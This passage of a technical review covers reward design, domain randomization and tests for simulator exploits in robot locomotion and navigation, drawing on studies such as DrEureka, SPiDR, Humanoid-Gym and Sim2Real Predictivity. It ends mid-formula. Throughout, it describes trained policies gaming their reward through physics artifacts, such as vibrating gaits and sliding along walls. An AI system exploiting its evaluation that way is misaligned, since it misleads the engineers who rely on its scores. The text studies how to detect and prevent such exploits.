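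A switching policy is harmless on hardware if it recognizes that the artifact is missing and walks normally. But it may have to try the vibration first, so each run on the robot could begin with a second of violent shaking. The policy could also learn the wrong cue, such as vibrating whenever it senses high friction because the artifact works only in simulated worlds with a friction coefficient above 0.8. A real floor with a coefficient of 0.9 would then trigger the exploit, even though there is no artifact to move the robot. The puck experiment did not look for exploits of this kind, which are hard to see in an average score.

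### How DrEureka chooses the ranges

Ma and colleagues' DrEureka chooses a reward first and then fits the randomization to it. GPT-4 does the designing in two of the method's three stages.

1. **Reward.** GPT-4 writes and revises candidate rewards in the loop described earlier. The task description includes a safety instruction, which for the walking Go1 asks for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 m, smooth leg movement and joints kept away from their limits.
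2. **Physics prior.** The program tests the best policy from the first stage in altered simulators to find out how far each parameter can move before the policy fails.
3. **Randomization.** GPT-4 receives those limits, picks the parameters to randomize and sets a range for each. It does this 16 times, and the program trains a new policy on each set of ranges with the same reward.

The safety instruction is there because the first stage selects rewards by their score in simulation. Ma and colleagues point out that a robot can often raise this score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. An engineer could add those terms afterwards, but would then have to find weights that balance them against the other terms.

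For walking, GPT-4 avoided a weighted sum. Its final reward multiplies its terms:

exp(−speed error) × exp(−5 × height error) × exp(−5 × tilt error) × exp(−0.1 × change of command),

and it is zero at any step where a joint passes its limit. The numbers inside the exponentials do the work of reward weights. A robot running at exactly 2 m/s with its body 10 cm too low and tilted by 10 degrees keeps only about a quarter of the reward. Under the human-written sum, the same posture would cost about 0.009 against a speed term of 0.02. The product also can't become negative, so the robot has no reason to end an episode early by falling.

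The second stage, which they call the reward-aware physics prior, works on one parameter at a time:

1. Set the parameter to a value from a broad list and leave all others at their defaults.
2. Run the first-stage policy in that simulator.
3. If the policy meets a success criterion, mark the value as feasible.
4. After trying all the values, take the smallest and largest feasible ones as the limits.

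The table shows how the ranges narrowed for some of the Go1's parameters:

| Parameter | Values searched | Limits from the prior | One range chosen by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift of the centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength, relative to normal | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
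| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |
| Speed added by a push (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The friction row means the policy met the criterion with a friction coefficient of zero, which is odd because no robot can push itself forward on a frictionless floor. One possible explanation is that PhysX averages the coefficients of the two touching surfaces by default, so the floor may have supplied some grip.

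Testing one parameter at a time keeps the search small, but two values that are each feasible alone may be too hard together, such as a heavy load with weak motors. The method can also fail if the first-stage policy already exploits the simulator. Suppose the policy vibrates, and the vibration works only with a friction coefficient above 0.8. The program would mark every lower value as infeasible, and if GPT-4 kept to those limits, training would contain only worlds in which the exploit works, returning the share p to 1. The method therefore relies on the safety instruction to produce a sound policy before the program measures any limits.

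### The Go1 on a five-metre track

Ma and colleagues tested the walking policies on a 5-metre laboratory track, with three training runs for each setup and a target speed of 2 m/s:

| Reward | Randomization | Average speed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.0 m/s | 0.0 m |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Ranges set by people | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
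| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Full width of the prior's limits | 1.43 m/s | 4.33 m |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Random choices within the limits | 0.98 m/s | 2.81 m |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4's choices within the limits | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4's choices without the limits | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Written by people | Ranges set by people | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |

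The first two rows repeat the comparison from the background section, in which only the reward differed. The second row shows that a policy trained without randomization could walk. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) accurately describes the zero as the result of a reward found without randomization or a safety instruction, but this description can suggest that the missing randomization caused the fall.

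Once the reward was sound, randomization raised the speed from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s (second and sixth rows). The speeds varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.25 m/s, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The best of the 16 sets of randomization ranges reached 1.83 m/s, but Ma and colleagues could identify it only by running all of them on the robot. Two methods that fitted the ranges to hardware trials reached at most 1.46 m/s.

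The table includes no test that combines randomization with the reward GPT-4 wrote without the safety instruction, so we don't know whether randomization alone would have stopped that reward from producing its foot-dragging gait. Such a test would be directly relevant to the two-gait example. The robot might have learned to walk under the same reward if the gait depended on an artifact that randomization could switch off, but randomization would have changed little if none of the listed parameters affects that artifact. The study does not show which physics error caused the zero.

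The policies trained without the prior failed differently. Of the 16, 15 were jerky and dangerous, often triggering the robot's motor power protection at once, and Ma and colleagues scored each of them as zero. The average of 0.09 m/s therefore comes from a single policy that ran at about 1.4 m/s and covered the whole track. Giving GPT-4 only the broad ranges used in the search produced almost the same result, again with 15 dangerous policies. These setups also had poor training curves in simulation. The randomization ranges seem to have made the task too hard to learn, which would explain the failures without a physics exploit.

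### Wider ranges make old weights too heavy

When the randomization ranges spanned the prior's full limits, the Go1 walked at 1.43 m/s but used more hip torque than with GPT-4's narrower ranges. Ma and colleagues attribute the extra torque to the wide ranges, especially for friction, which made the robot use more force than it needed.

The gripping example from the section on robot hands shows how this happens and what it does to a weight. The reward there is 1 for holding a 1 kg object minus λ × N², where N is the force of each finger, and with a friction coefficient fixed at 1 the best grip is 4.9 newtons. Now let the coefficient vary evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A grip of N newtons holds the object only in worlds where the coefficient is at least 4.9/N, so the average reward is

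(1.5 − 4.9/N) − λN²

for grips between about 3.3 and 9.8 newtons. At a λ of 0.01, this is highest at 6.3 newtons, and the hand drops the object in 28% of the worlds. The penalty was light enough for the fixed simulator but has become too heavy. Holding the object in the slipperiest worlds takes so much effort that the policy does better by giving up on them.

| Friction coefficient in training | Force needed to hold in every world | Largest λ at which that force scores best |
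|---|---|---|
| 1.0 only | 4.9 N | 0.042 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.8 N | 0.0026 |
| 0.25 to 1.75 | 19.6 N | 0.0002 |

In the fixed simulator, no value of λ could make a 9.8-newton grip score highest. Randomization makes that possible, but only if the engineer cuts λ to a sixteenth of its former limit. The policy then presses with 9.8 newtons even on surfaces where half that force would be enough. If the engineer widens the range again, the best policy presses with 19.6 newtons, which may be more than the real motors can sustain. A policy that could detect the object slipping and adjust its grip would avoid much of this unnecessary force.

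Walking also limits how large the effort penalty λ can be. If a gait that doesn't exploit physics errors takes an effort of 2 in ordinary worlds and 6 with a heavy load, its reward under load is 1.0 − 6λ, which turns negative when λ passes 0.17, compared with 0.5 in ordinary worlds. A policy that recognizes the load may then stand still whenever it is heavy. Randomization thus lowers both the smallest penalty that removes an exploit and the largest at which walking still earns a positive reward, so a weight tuned in one simulator can fall outside the new limits.

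DrEureka avoids part of this problem by fitting the randomization ranges to the reward, limiting them to values at which the first-stage policy still succeeds. An engineer with good measurements of the real robot might instead set the ranges by what the robot could plausibly meet and then retune the weights, because narrowing the ranges to suit a reward can exclude the real robot's friction or mass.

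Randomizing physics too widely can make a policy worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained over very different physics may behave cautiously even on the ordinary robot, and advises engineers to measure the important parameters first and randomize what remains uncertain. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* found a typical forward speed error of 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones, so too little variation did more harm than too much on this platform. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

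*CycleRL* (2026) studied reward weights and domain randomization in separate experiments on a self-balancing bicycle. Removing the penalty on fast command changes increased the errors in heading and speed. Deploying a policy trained without full randomization increased the heading error by 4.01 degrees and the speed error by 0.31 m/s. *CycleRL* describes a slightly conservative policy as an acceptable tradeoff for deployment across varying conditions.

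None of these three studies varies the reward weights and the randomization ranges together. *HARBOR* (2026), a framework in which AI agents set up robot training, also handles them separately. One stage tunes the reward until the simulated success rate reaches a target, and another adds randomization. A useful experiment would train policies on every combination of, say, four torque weights and three friction ranges, with several random seeds for each of the 12 combinations, and run all the policies on the robot. This would show how much the best weight changes as the range widens.

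### A quadruped that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) concluded that randomizing a robot's simulated physics can be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for transfer to hardware. They trained a Unitree Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and pace in Isaac Gym without randomization, and both gaits worked on the real robot. It carried 10 kg of bricks while trotting and 8 kg while pacing. Earlier work on the same model of robot had needed further adaptation on hardware.

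They traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controllers were soft, with a stiffness of 40 compared with 220 in the earlier work. When they removed the velocity estimate, the pacing robot fell sideways. When they raised the stiffness to 160, the trotting robot moved stiffly and sometimes kicked backwards because a foot had not landed when the policy's timing required it to. Adding randomization of mass, inertia, controller stiffness and delay did not make either policy work on hardware.

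Domain randomization often made the policies less robust in simulation. For the pacing policy without a velocity estimate, it reduced the sideways push the policy could tolerate from 22 to 13 newtons and the extra mass it could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. With the original design, a trotting policy trained with randomization reached 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot, compared with 1.1 m/s without randomization.

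Delay was the exception. Policies trained without randomization failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained only with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds still worked at 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend finding out which modelling errors matter and randomizing only those. Real delays on the Laikago were below 4 milliseconds, so the robot did not need this tolerance for delay in ordinary use.

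These results are easier to reconcile with DrEureka's after a look at the reward. Xie and colleagues rewarded the robot for following a rough sketch of each gait:

0.4 × joint angles + 0.3 × body position + 0.3 × body orientation,

where each term is close to 1 when the robot matches the sketch. A robot that shakes its legs or drags a hip scores badly on such a reward even if the simulator lets it travel fast. With little to gain from an exploit, randomization had little to remove, and the loss of speed remained. Fey and colleagues' jumping G1 shows the same dependence on the reward, since its standard motor model was good enough for copying a jump but failed once the reward was for height.

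Xie and colleagues also did not report tests with different floor friction, the parameter that matters most for false grip, because they had not found it to be a significant problem in practice. They counted a simulated test as passed if the robot stayed balanced for more than 10 seconds, even if it did not match the commanded speed. They expect a larger sim-to-real gap for running and jumping.

### Charging for disagreement between simulators

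An average over simulated worlds can hide a serious failure. Suppose a policy causes no collisions in 90% of the worlds and one per run in the other 10%. Its average is 0.1 collisions per run, which satisfies a limit of 0.2. If the real robot resembles the worlds in that 10%, it collides on every run.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, address this with a more pessimistic form of randomization. They separate the reward from a cost, such as collisions, and require the cost to stay within a budget d. They then prove a bound of this form:

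real cost ≤ average simulated cost + K × average mismatch between simulated and real physics.

The factor K equals γL/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future costs and L measures how sharply the future cost can change with the robot's state. When γ is 0.99, K is 99 times L, so a small mismatch can have a large effect.

Nobody can measure the mismatch without the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators. At every step of training:

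1. One randomly drawn simulator moves the robot forward as usual.
2. Several others, with different random parameters, each predict the next state from the same state and command.
3. The program adds up the variances of their predictions for each part of the state. Call the sum v.
4. The cost of the step becomes the ordinary cost plus κ × v, where κ is a weight that the engineer chooses.

In a simplified version of the two-gait example, v is the variance in speed across worlds. The honest gait always walks at 1.0 m/s, so its v is zero. For the vibrating gait, v is p(1 − p) × 1.3². When p is 0.9, the vibrating gait averages 1.17 m/s and would score higher than the honest gait under ordinary randomization without an effort penalty. But its v is about 0.15, so a κ of 1 and a budget of 0.1 would rule it out regardless of its average speed.

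The method would also help if the policy had memory. At a p of 0.7, the policy that switches gaits still vibrates in 70% of the worlds. In those worlds, v is about 0.35 because vibration fails in some of the other simulators. The average over all worlds is then 0.25, which again exceeds the budget. The policy cannot remove the disagreement by recognizing the current world, because the program computes it from other worlds. Although As and colleagues mainly study policies without memory, they say their results extend directly to policies that use their history.

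As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a fast remote-controlled car, with five trials per policy, and on a Unitree Go1, with ten. On both robots, policies trained with ordinary randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while the SPiDR policies stayed within it. SPiDR also did better at the car's task, because the policy trained with ordinary randomization often overshot its target. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and hardware. The team also ran RAMU, an existing robust training method, with its default settings. Policies trained with RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, whereas the SPiDR policies completed every trial without falling.

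In tests on three simulated robots, eight extra simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and running up to 32 on a graphics processor made training only slightly longer.

The engineer still has to choose κ in SPiDR. The policy can still benefit from uncertain motions if κ is too small. As and colleagues acknowledge that too large a value may make it avoid fast motions that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality. SPiDR's guarantee also assumes that κ × v is at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch. If every simulator has the same contact fault, they all predict the same false push, which adds nothing to v.

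## Tests that expose an exploit before the robot runs

An engineer can look for a physics exploit by freezing the trained policy and running it with different simulated physics. The easiest tests only require editing a configuration file. Testing in a second physics engine takes more work because someone has to rebuild the robot model there.

Each comparison should use many runs, with the same starting states and commands at each setting. With 100 runs per setting, a drop in success rate from 90% to 80% is only twice its standard error of 5 percentage points. With 4,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.8 points. Testing a controller that already works on the robot under the same changes also helps, because any policy may perform slightly worse when the physics changes.

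### Finer simulation settings

Halving the time step reduces errors that build up between contact checks. In the earlier example of a foot landing on a spring-like floor at 1 m/s, reducing the step from 5 to 2.5 milliseconds cuts the rebound from 1.5 to 1.04 m/s. A gait that gets part of its speed from such rebounds would slow down. The engineer also has to double the number of time steps per command so that the policy still acts 50 times a second. Otherwise, the more frequent commands might cause the slowdown.

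Halving the time step a second time helps show how large the error is. Suppose a robot walks at 1.30 m/s with a 5-millisecond step and 1.15 m/s with a 2.5-millisecond step. If the error is proportional to the time step, the speed without the error is about 1.00 m/s, and a 1.25-millisecond step should give about 1.08 m/s.

Such a drop shows that the simulated score depends on the time step, but not that the policy will fail on hardware, because a robot that walks at 1.00 m/s may be good enough. A steady score doesn't rule out an exploit. For example, the time step has no effect on the creep of a loaded foot, and under the PhysX 4 rule a shorter step pushes bodies out of a given overlap faster.

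Raising the number of solver iterations, for example from 4 to 16, tests whether the policy depends on contact forces that were wrong because the solver stopped early. If performance drops, the policy does depend on them, although it may have adapted its balance to those forces without gaining from them. If performance doesn't change, the solver had probably already converged for that motion. More iterations don't correct errors in the contact model itself, such as those from approximating the round friction cone with a pyramid.

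Stiffer contacts expose policies that rely on soft ones. In the earlier MuJoCo example, raising the impedance from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the creep of a loaded foot from 11 to about 1 mm/s. A robot that had used this creep to spread its feet would then need the motor torques it had avoided. But a real rubber foot is also soft, so a drop in performance may mean only that the stiffer simulation is less realistic. Stiffer contacts also need shorter time steps. Quadrupling a spring's stiffness halves the duration of a bounce, so the engineer has to halve the time step to keep the same accuracy.

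The three changes affect the artifacts described earlier in different ways:

| Artifact | Half the time step | More solver iterations | Stiffer contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy gained in a bounce | Usually weaker | No effect on a plain spring | Stronger, unless the time step shrinks too |
| Push-out from a deep overlap | Rarer, but faster at the same depth | Often weaker | Shallower overlaps |
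| Creep of a loaded foot | No effect | No effect | Weaker |
| Extra grip on a pyramid's diagonal | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Missed collision | Rarer | No effect | No effect |
| Solver stopping early | Often weaker | Weaker | Often stronger |

### Logging overlap and energy

A penetration log records the deepest overlap between each pair of bodies at every time step. The depth that suggests an exploit depends on the task. A foot landing at 1 m/s can sink almost 5 mm into the ground in one 5-millisecond step without any exploit, whereas a 0.75 mm overlap lets a peg into a hole that it should miss.

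Using the log, the engineer can count every run with a deep overlap as a failure and see how far the success rate falls. A large fall shows that success and overlap occur together, but not that overlap caused the success, since faster gaits may also land harder. Capping the push-out velocity and running the policy again tests the cause more directly. If the robot then slows down, the push-out was probably adding speed. The log does not include collisions that the engine misses.

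An energy balance can detect a floor that drives the robot forward. Over any period,

energy from contacts = change in the robot's energy − work done by the motors + energy lost in the joints.

Suppose a simulated robot walks steadily for ten seconds and ends with the same energy it started with. Its motors do 150 joules of work, and friction and damping in the joints remove 200, so the other 50 joules must come from somewhere else. A motionless floor can return only the energy it stored during a landing. The engineer has to switch off random pushes for this test or include their work in the sum.

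Calculating the energy balance separately for each landing is better, because losses at one contact can hide gains at another. The foot that lands on the spring with 0.5 joules and leaves with 1.125 has gained 0.625 joules, but if two other landings each lose 1 joule, the total is still negative and looks normal.

A surplus in the energy balance shows that the simulation created energy, but the error may be in how it integrates motion rather than how it handles contacts, as it was for Sims's swimmers. If a shorter time step removes the surplus and also slows the robot, an exploit becomes much more likely. The energy balance can't reveal excess friction, creep or missed collisions, because these errors can occur without adding energy.

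A simulation can also be internally consistent and still be wrong. Singh tested this in the learned simulators of the ANYmal D by forcing the predicted joint angles to agree with the predicted joint speeds. This made the prediction error after 368 steps 2.3 times as large.

### Running the policy in a second engine

A sim-to-sim test runs the policy in a different simulator from the one it was trained in. It can expose artifacts that cannot be removed by changing the training simulator's settings, such as the shape of its friction limit.

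Gu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Humanoid-Gym*, built this test into a set of tools for training walking humanoids. It works as follows:

1. Training runs 8,192 simulated robots in Isaac Gym. Friction varies between 0.1 and 2.0, the load by about 5 kg either way, and the delay between 0 and 10 milliseconds.
2. The engineer runs the finished policy in MuJoCo without further training, on flat ground like that used in training and on harder, uneven ground.
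3. The policy then goes to the real robot, again without further training.

Gu and colleagues used two humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall. They first adjusted the MuJoCo model until its leg, swinging in a sine wave, followed nearly the same path as the real leg. They then plotted the motion of the left knee and ankle over five seconds of walking at 0.5 m/s. The MuJoCo curves looked closer to the real ones than the Isaac Gym curves.

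The policies crossed both kinds of simulated ground and walked on the real robots, but Gu and colleagues give no success rates and no example of a policy that worked in Isaac Gym and failed in MuJoCo. Their results therefore do not show how often the test catches an exploit. Their reward also made an exploit unlikely. Its largest weight was 1.5, for following a reference motion of the joints, compared with 1.2 for matching the commanded velocity. A robot that vibrated across the floor would have lost much of the reward for following the reference motion.

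*From Language to Locomotion* (2025) follows the same sequence with a Unitree G1, and cites *Humanoid-Gym* for the claim that MuJoCo's dynamics are more realistic than Isaac Gym's. The evidence for that claim came from a MuJoCo model that Gu and colleagues had fitted to a different robot, so the claim may not hold for a model of another robot that uses default settings. On the real G1, commands take 18 to 30 milliseconds to arrive. Unless the MuJoCo model includes that delay, success in MuJoCo is no evidence that the policy can cope with it.

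Morgenstein and colleagues go further and train in the second engine. They develop a behaviour in Isaac Lab, then train a new policy to imitate it in MuJoCo. Their MuJoCo model includes the closed loops in the robot's linkages, and they have validated it against hardware. If the original behaviour depends on an artifact of Isaac Lab, the new policy should have trouble reproducing it. But MuJoCo is then no longer an independent test, because the new policy may have learned to use MuJoCo's artifacts.

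### What a failure in the second engine means

A large drop between engines can have several causes. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained simple simulated robots in the DART engine with randomized physics and tested them in MuJoCo. They also added a delay in MuJoCo that had been absent in training. For each robot they trained a task policy to move fast and a protective policy mainly to avoid falling:

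| Robot | Added delay | Return kept by the task policy | Return kept by the protective policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 ms | 29% | 99% |
| HalfCheetah | 16 ms | 14% | 94% |
| Walker2D | 50 ms | 39% | 95% |

The task policies may have exploited DART's contacts, especially as their reward for speed had no upper limit. They may also have failed because of the delay, or because fast running leaves less margin for any change. Yu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. The protective policies often learned to stand still, which works in almost any simulator. A small drop is therefore weak evidence for a policy unless the policy also performs the task.

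Yu and colleagues also quadrupled the reward bonus for staying upright, which raised the average task score in MuJoCo from 402 to 681 for the Hopper and from 290 to 538 for the HalfCheetah. The larger bonus made the policies more robust to the combined changes, but the scores do not show whether it removed an exploit.

A hypothetical example shows how often testing in a second physics engine could lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 policies exploit errors in the first engine, and 80% of those fail in the second, along with 30% of the rest. Only 16 of the 40 failures would involve an exploit, and four of the 60 policies that pass would still depend on errors in the first engine.

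An engineer can narrow down the cause of a failure in stages:

1. Run a controller that works on the real robot in the second engine. If it falls too, the new robot model is probably at fault.
2. Send the same joint commands to a robot hanging in the air in both engines. Differences in its motion come from the motors, masses or joint settings, because its feet touch nothing.
3. Match those settings and the delays, then run the policy again. If it still fails, try the first engine's friction and contact softness.
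4. If it fails only when the contacts differ, check the overlap and energy logs from the original engine.

Even then, the policy may be relying on a contact property that the first engine models correctly and the second does not.

Two engines can also share an error. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim may, for example, because both use PhysX. Even unrelated engines often load the same robot description, which can contain a wrong mass or leave out flexible links. A policy can then pass the test and still fail on hardware because both simulators misrepresent or omit the same property.

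### Robots that slid along walls

Only runs on a real robot can show how well a simulator predicts performance. One measure is the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real scores of several policies. It is 1 if the real scores rise exactly linearly with the simulated ones and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. A simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount still has a correlation of 1. It can be used to choose between policies, but not to predict how well the chosen one will do.

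*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured this correlation for nine navigation policies. Each policy drove a small wheeled robot through a room with cardboard obstacles and had to stop within 20 centimetres of a goal. The researchers made a 3D scan of the room and ran the same routes in Habitat, the simulator where they had trained the policies. Each policy attempted five routes three times in each of three room layouts, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in simulation. The robot runs took 40.5 hours.

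Habitat let the robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its starting and ending positions, even if that line went through an obstacle. A policy could therefore shorten its measured path by driving into a corner and sliding round it.

Kadian and colleagues then switched sliding off for the simulated tests, without retraining the policies:

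| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by path-weighted success, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Turning off sliding in the simulator, with the reward weights unchanged, raised the correlation between simulated and real performance because it removed a false advantage from the simulated scores. With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, although real success rates varied widely.

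Because there were only nine policies, the success correlations are uncertain, with rough 95% intervals of −0.55 to 0.75 for the first and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also used these nine policies to choose the new setting, searching over sliding and the amount of random error in the robot's movements, and did not test it on new policies. But the random error was zero in both settings compared here, so the improvement came from changing only the sliding.

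The study shows clearly that sliding distorted the simulated tests, even for policies that had never trained with it. One policy trained without sliding had a path-weighted success of 0.69 in simulation when the test allowed sliding and 0.42 when it did not. Its score on the real robot was 0.44. The evidence that learning to slide harms a policy on hardware is less clear. On the real robot, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The two groups also differed in how much random movement error they had in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding.

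*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) disabled sliding in its tests so that policies could not exploit it.

### Rank agreement in manipulation

An engineer choosing between reward weights mainly needs the simulator to rank the resulting policies correctly. Large ranking mistakes matter more than small ones, but a standard rank correlation does not distinguish between them. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced mean maximum rank violation, a measure that does, and SIMPLER, a set of simulated manipulation tests.

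For each policy, the calculation takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. It then averages these values over all policies. A lower average is better.

For example, suppose policies A, B and C succeed on a real robot 90%, 50% and 45% of the time. A simulator that swaps B and C has an error of 0.05 for each, so its average score is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 0.033. One that swaps A and B scores (0.40 + 0.40 + 0)/3, or 0.267. Each simulator ranks one pair in the wrong order, but an engineer who relies on the ranking would lose at most five percentage points of real success from the first mistake and 40 from the second.

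On tasks such as picking up a drink can and opening a drawer, SIMPLER's simulated results for six policies agreed closely with results on real robots, with an average rank violation of 0.056 (lower is better) and a Pearson correlation of 0.924. Ranking the same policies by how closely they predicted recorded human actions agreed less well, at 0.375 and 0.308. Worse stiffness and damping values for the simulated arm's joint control raised the rank violation for picking up the can from 0.031 to 0.070 or 0.100. Moderate changes to the can's mass, the gripper's friction and the drawer's friction altered success rates by up to 15%, but the agreement remained strong.

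These results may not apply to policies trained in simulation. Li and colleagues tested policies trained on real robot data, which had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The same simulator could rank these policies well and still overrate one trained in it for millions of steps. The six policies also included one from the beginning of training and one from the end, which are easy to tell apart.

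Li and colleagues also found good agreement in SAPIEN and Isaac Sim. Both simulators use PhysX, so this is a weaker check on contact errors than a comparison with MuJoCo would be.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) provides a newer and larger set of simulated tests. Its picking scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 real picking trials. The correlations were also positive for opening and closing tasks, but they were based on fewer real trials and were more uncertain.

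### Accurate predictions and policies that fall

An engineer might test the simulator instead of the policies by comparing its predictions with recorded motion. Singh's audit of learned simulators for the ANYmal D shows how this can mislead. Singh ranked 19 simulators (the published network and the 18 fine-tuned copies) by prediction error and by how well policies trained in them walked.

Singh evaluated the policies in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, not on hardware. Singh first checked that a policy from the published network's developers could walk in that model, and it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Singh also had to replace the original score, which ranked two simulators third and fourth of nine although their policies only stood still. The new score was 0.069 for standing still and 0.942 for the developers' policy.

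Simulators with lower prediction error one or eight steps ahead tended to produce worse walking policies. The rank correlation between eight-step accuracy and walking was about −0.4, where 1 would mean that more accurate simulators always produced better walkers. Choosing the three simulators with the lowest one-step or eight-step error would have selected three whose policies failed. For accuracy 100 steps ahead, the correlation was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65, so choosing simulators by that error could be useful or misleading.

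High scores in the learned simulators were no more reliable. In a pilot study, policies trained in three simulator networks that Singh had built from scratch earned average returns of 3.79 to 5.13 there but fell in every MuJoCo episode. A policy trained in the published network earned 2.07 in that network and fell in 10% of MuJoCo episodes.

Running the developers' working policy inside each simulator was a much better predictor of how well new policies would walk. The new policies' walking scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how well the working policy followed its commands in the simulator, and 0.84 with how much the network's five output heads disagreed while that policy walked. An engineer who already has a working controller could run a similar test on an ordinary simulator before training a new one in it.

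This evidence is provisional. It comes from secondary tests, and the audit's main comparisons, whose rules Singh had fixed in advance, were inconclusive. All 19 simulators also came from the same published network, so the test may have measured only how much each copy differed from the simulator that the developers' policy already suited.

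## Using hardware results to change the weights or the simulator

A quadruped may walk well in simulation, pass the engineer's checks, and then shake and fall on its first run in the laboratory. The engineer could raise a penalty, such as the one on changes in the command, and retrain the policy. Wider randomization might produce a policy that copes with whatever went wrong. A slower option is to find out how the simulator differs from the robot and correct the simulator.

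Raising a penalty or widening a randomization range is quicker than finding out why the robot failed, but an engineer who doesn't know the cause may raise the wrong penalty. The next policy may then walk more slowly and still fall.

### Why one fall is weak evidence

Shaking can come from late motors, loose joints, noisy sensors or a gait that needed a false contact force. A fall is even less specific. For example, an engineer might begin with three possible simulator faults that seem equally likely. The second column of the table gives an invented chance that each one would make the robot fall on a given run:

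| Fault in the simulator | Chance of a fall | Probability after one fall | Probability after a fall and a late knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing motor delay | 60% | 43% | 87% |
| Too much friction | 50% | 36% | 8% |
| Wrong mass | 30% | 21% | 5% |

The fall hardly helps identify the fault, because any of these faults could easily cause one. The engineer then notices in the recording that the real knee follows its commands 15 milliseconds later than the simulated knee. If a delay missing from the simulator would produce this difference 90% of the time, and each of the other faults only 10% of the time, the missing delay becomes by far the most likely cause. This calculation assumes a single fault, but real simulators often have several at once.

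### From the recording to a retest

A diagnosis might go like this:

1. Record the commands, joint angles, joint speeds, motor currents and body tilt on one clock. Use foot switches or fast video to find out when each foot lands and whether it slides.
2. Run the same policy several more times. If the robot falls only when its battery is low, that already narrows the search.
3. Put the simulated robot in a recorded state, send it the recorded commands and compare its motion with the real robot's.
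4. Compare the joint angles of a leg in the air first, since ground contact affects them least. Then compare landing times and sliding.
5. Change one property of the simulator, such as the motor delay, and run the original policy there. If the simulated robot now shakes at the same frequency as the real one, that property can explain the failure.
6. Train a new policy in the corrected simulator with the old reward weights. Alternate the old and new policies on the robot, so that a draining battery affects both.

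If the engineer also raised a penalty before the last step, a better result would not show which change had helped.

The replays in step 3 need to be short because small errors build up. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recorded a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in Isaac Sim and replayed its commands in Isaac Gym. The average error in body position was 19.5 mm for replays of a quarter of a second, 33.3 mm for half a second and 80.8 mm for a full second. After a long replay, the simulated robot may be in a different posture from the real one, so even a perfect motor model would produce different motion. Restarting from a recorded state every quarter of a second avoids most of this drift.

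Two errors can also cancel each other. If the simulated robot is too heavy and its motors are too strong, correcting only the mass may make the replay less accurate, so the engineer has to test the two changes together as well as separately.

The comparison usually points towards one kind of change:

| What the engineer finds | Most promising change |
|---|---|
| The simulated robot has the same fault | The reward |
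| The motion matches, but parts wear out or break | A penalty on the load that damages them |
| The joints move differently with the feet in the air | The motor model |
| The joints match until a foot lands | Friction or contact settings |
| The result varies with the floor, the battery or the individual robot | Randomization over that variation |

### Shaking that wore out Cassie

Cassie is a two-legged robot about a metre tall, built by Agility Robotics. In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019), Xie, Clary and colleagues first trained it in the MuJoCo simulator to follow a reference motion. The real robot could step in place, but its pelvis shook, causing excessive wear. The pelvis also shook in simulation, but the robot could still do its task there.

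This was not a physics exploit, because the simulator had predicted the shaking correctly, but the reward took no account of wear. The team replaced it with

0.5 × exp(−ω²) + 0.5 × (velocity term),

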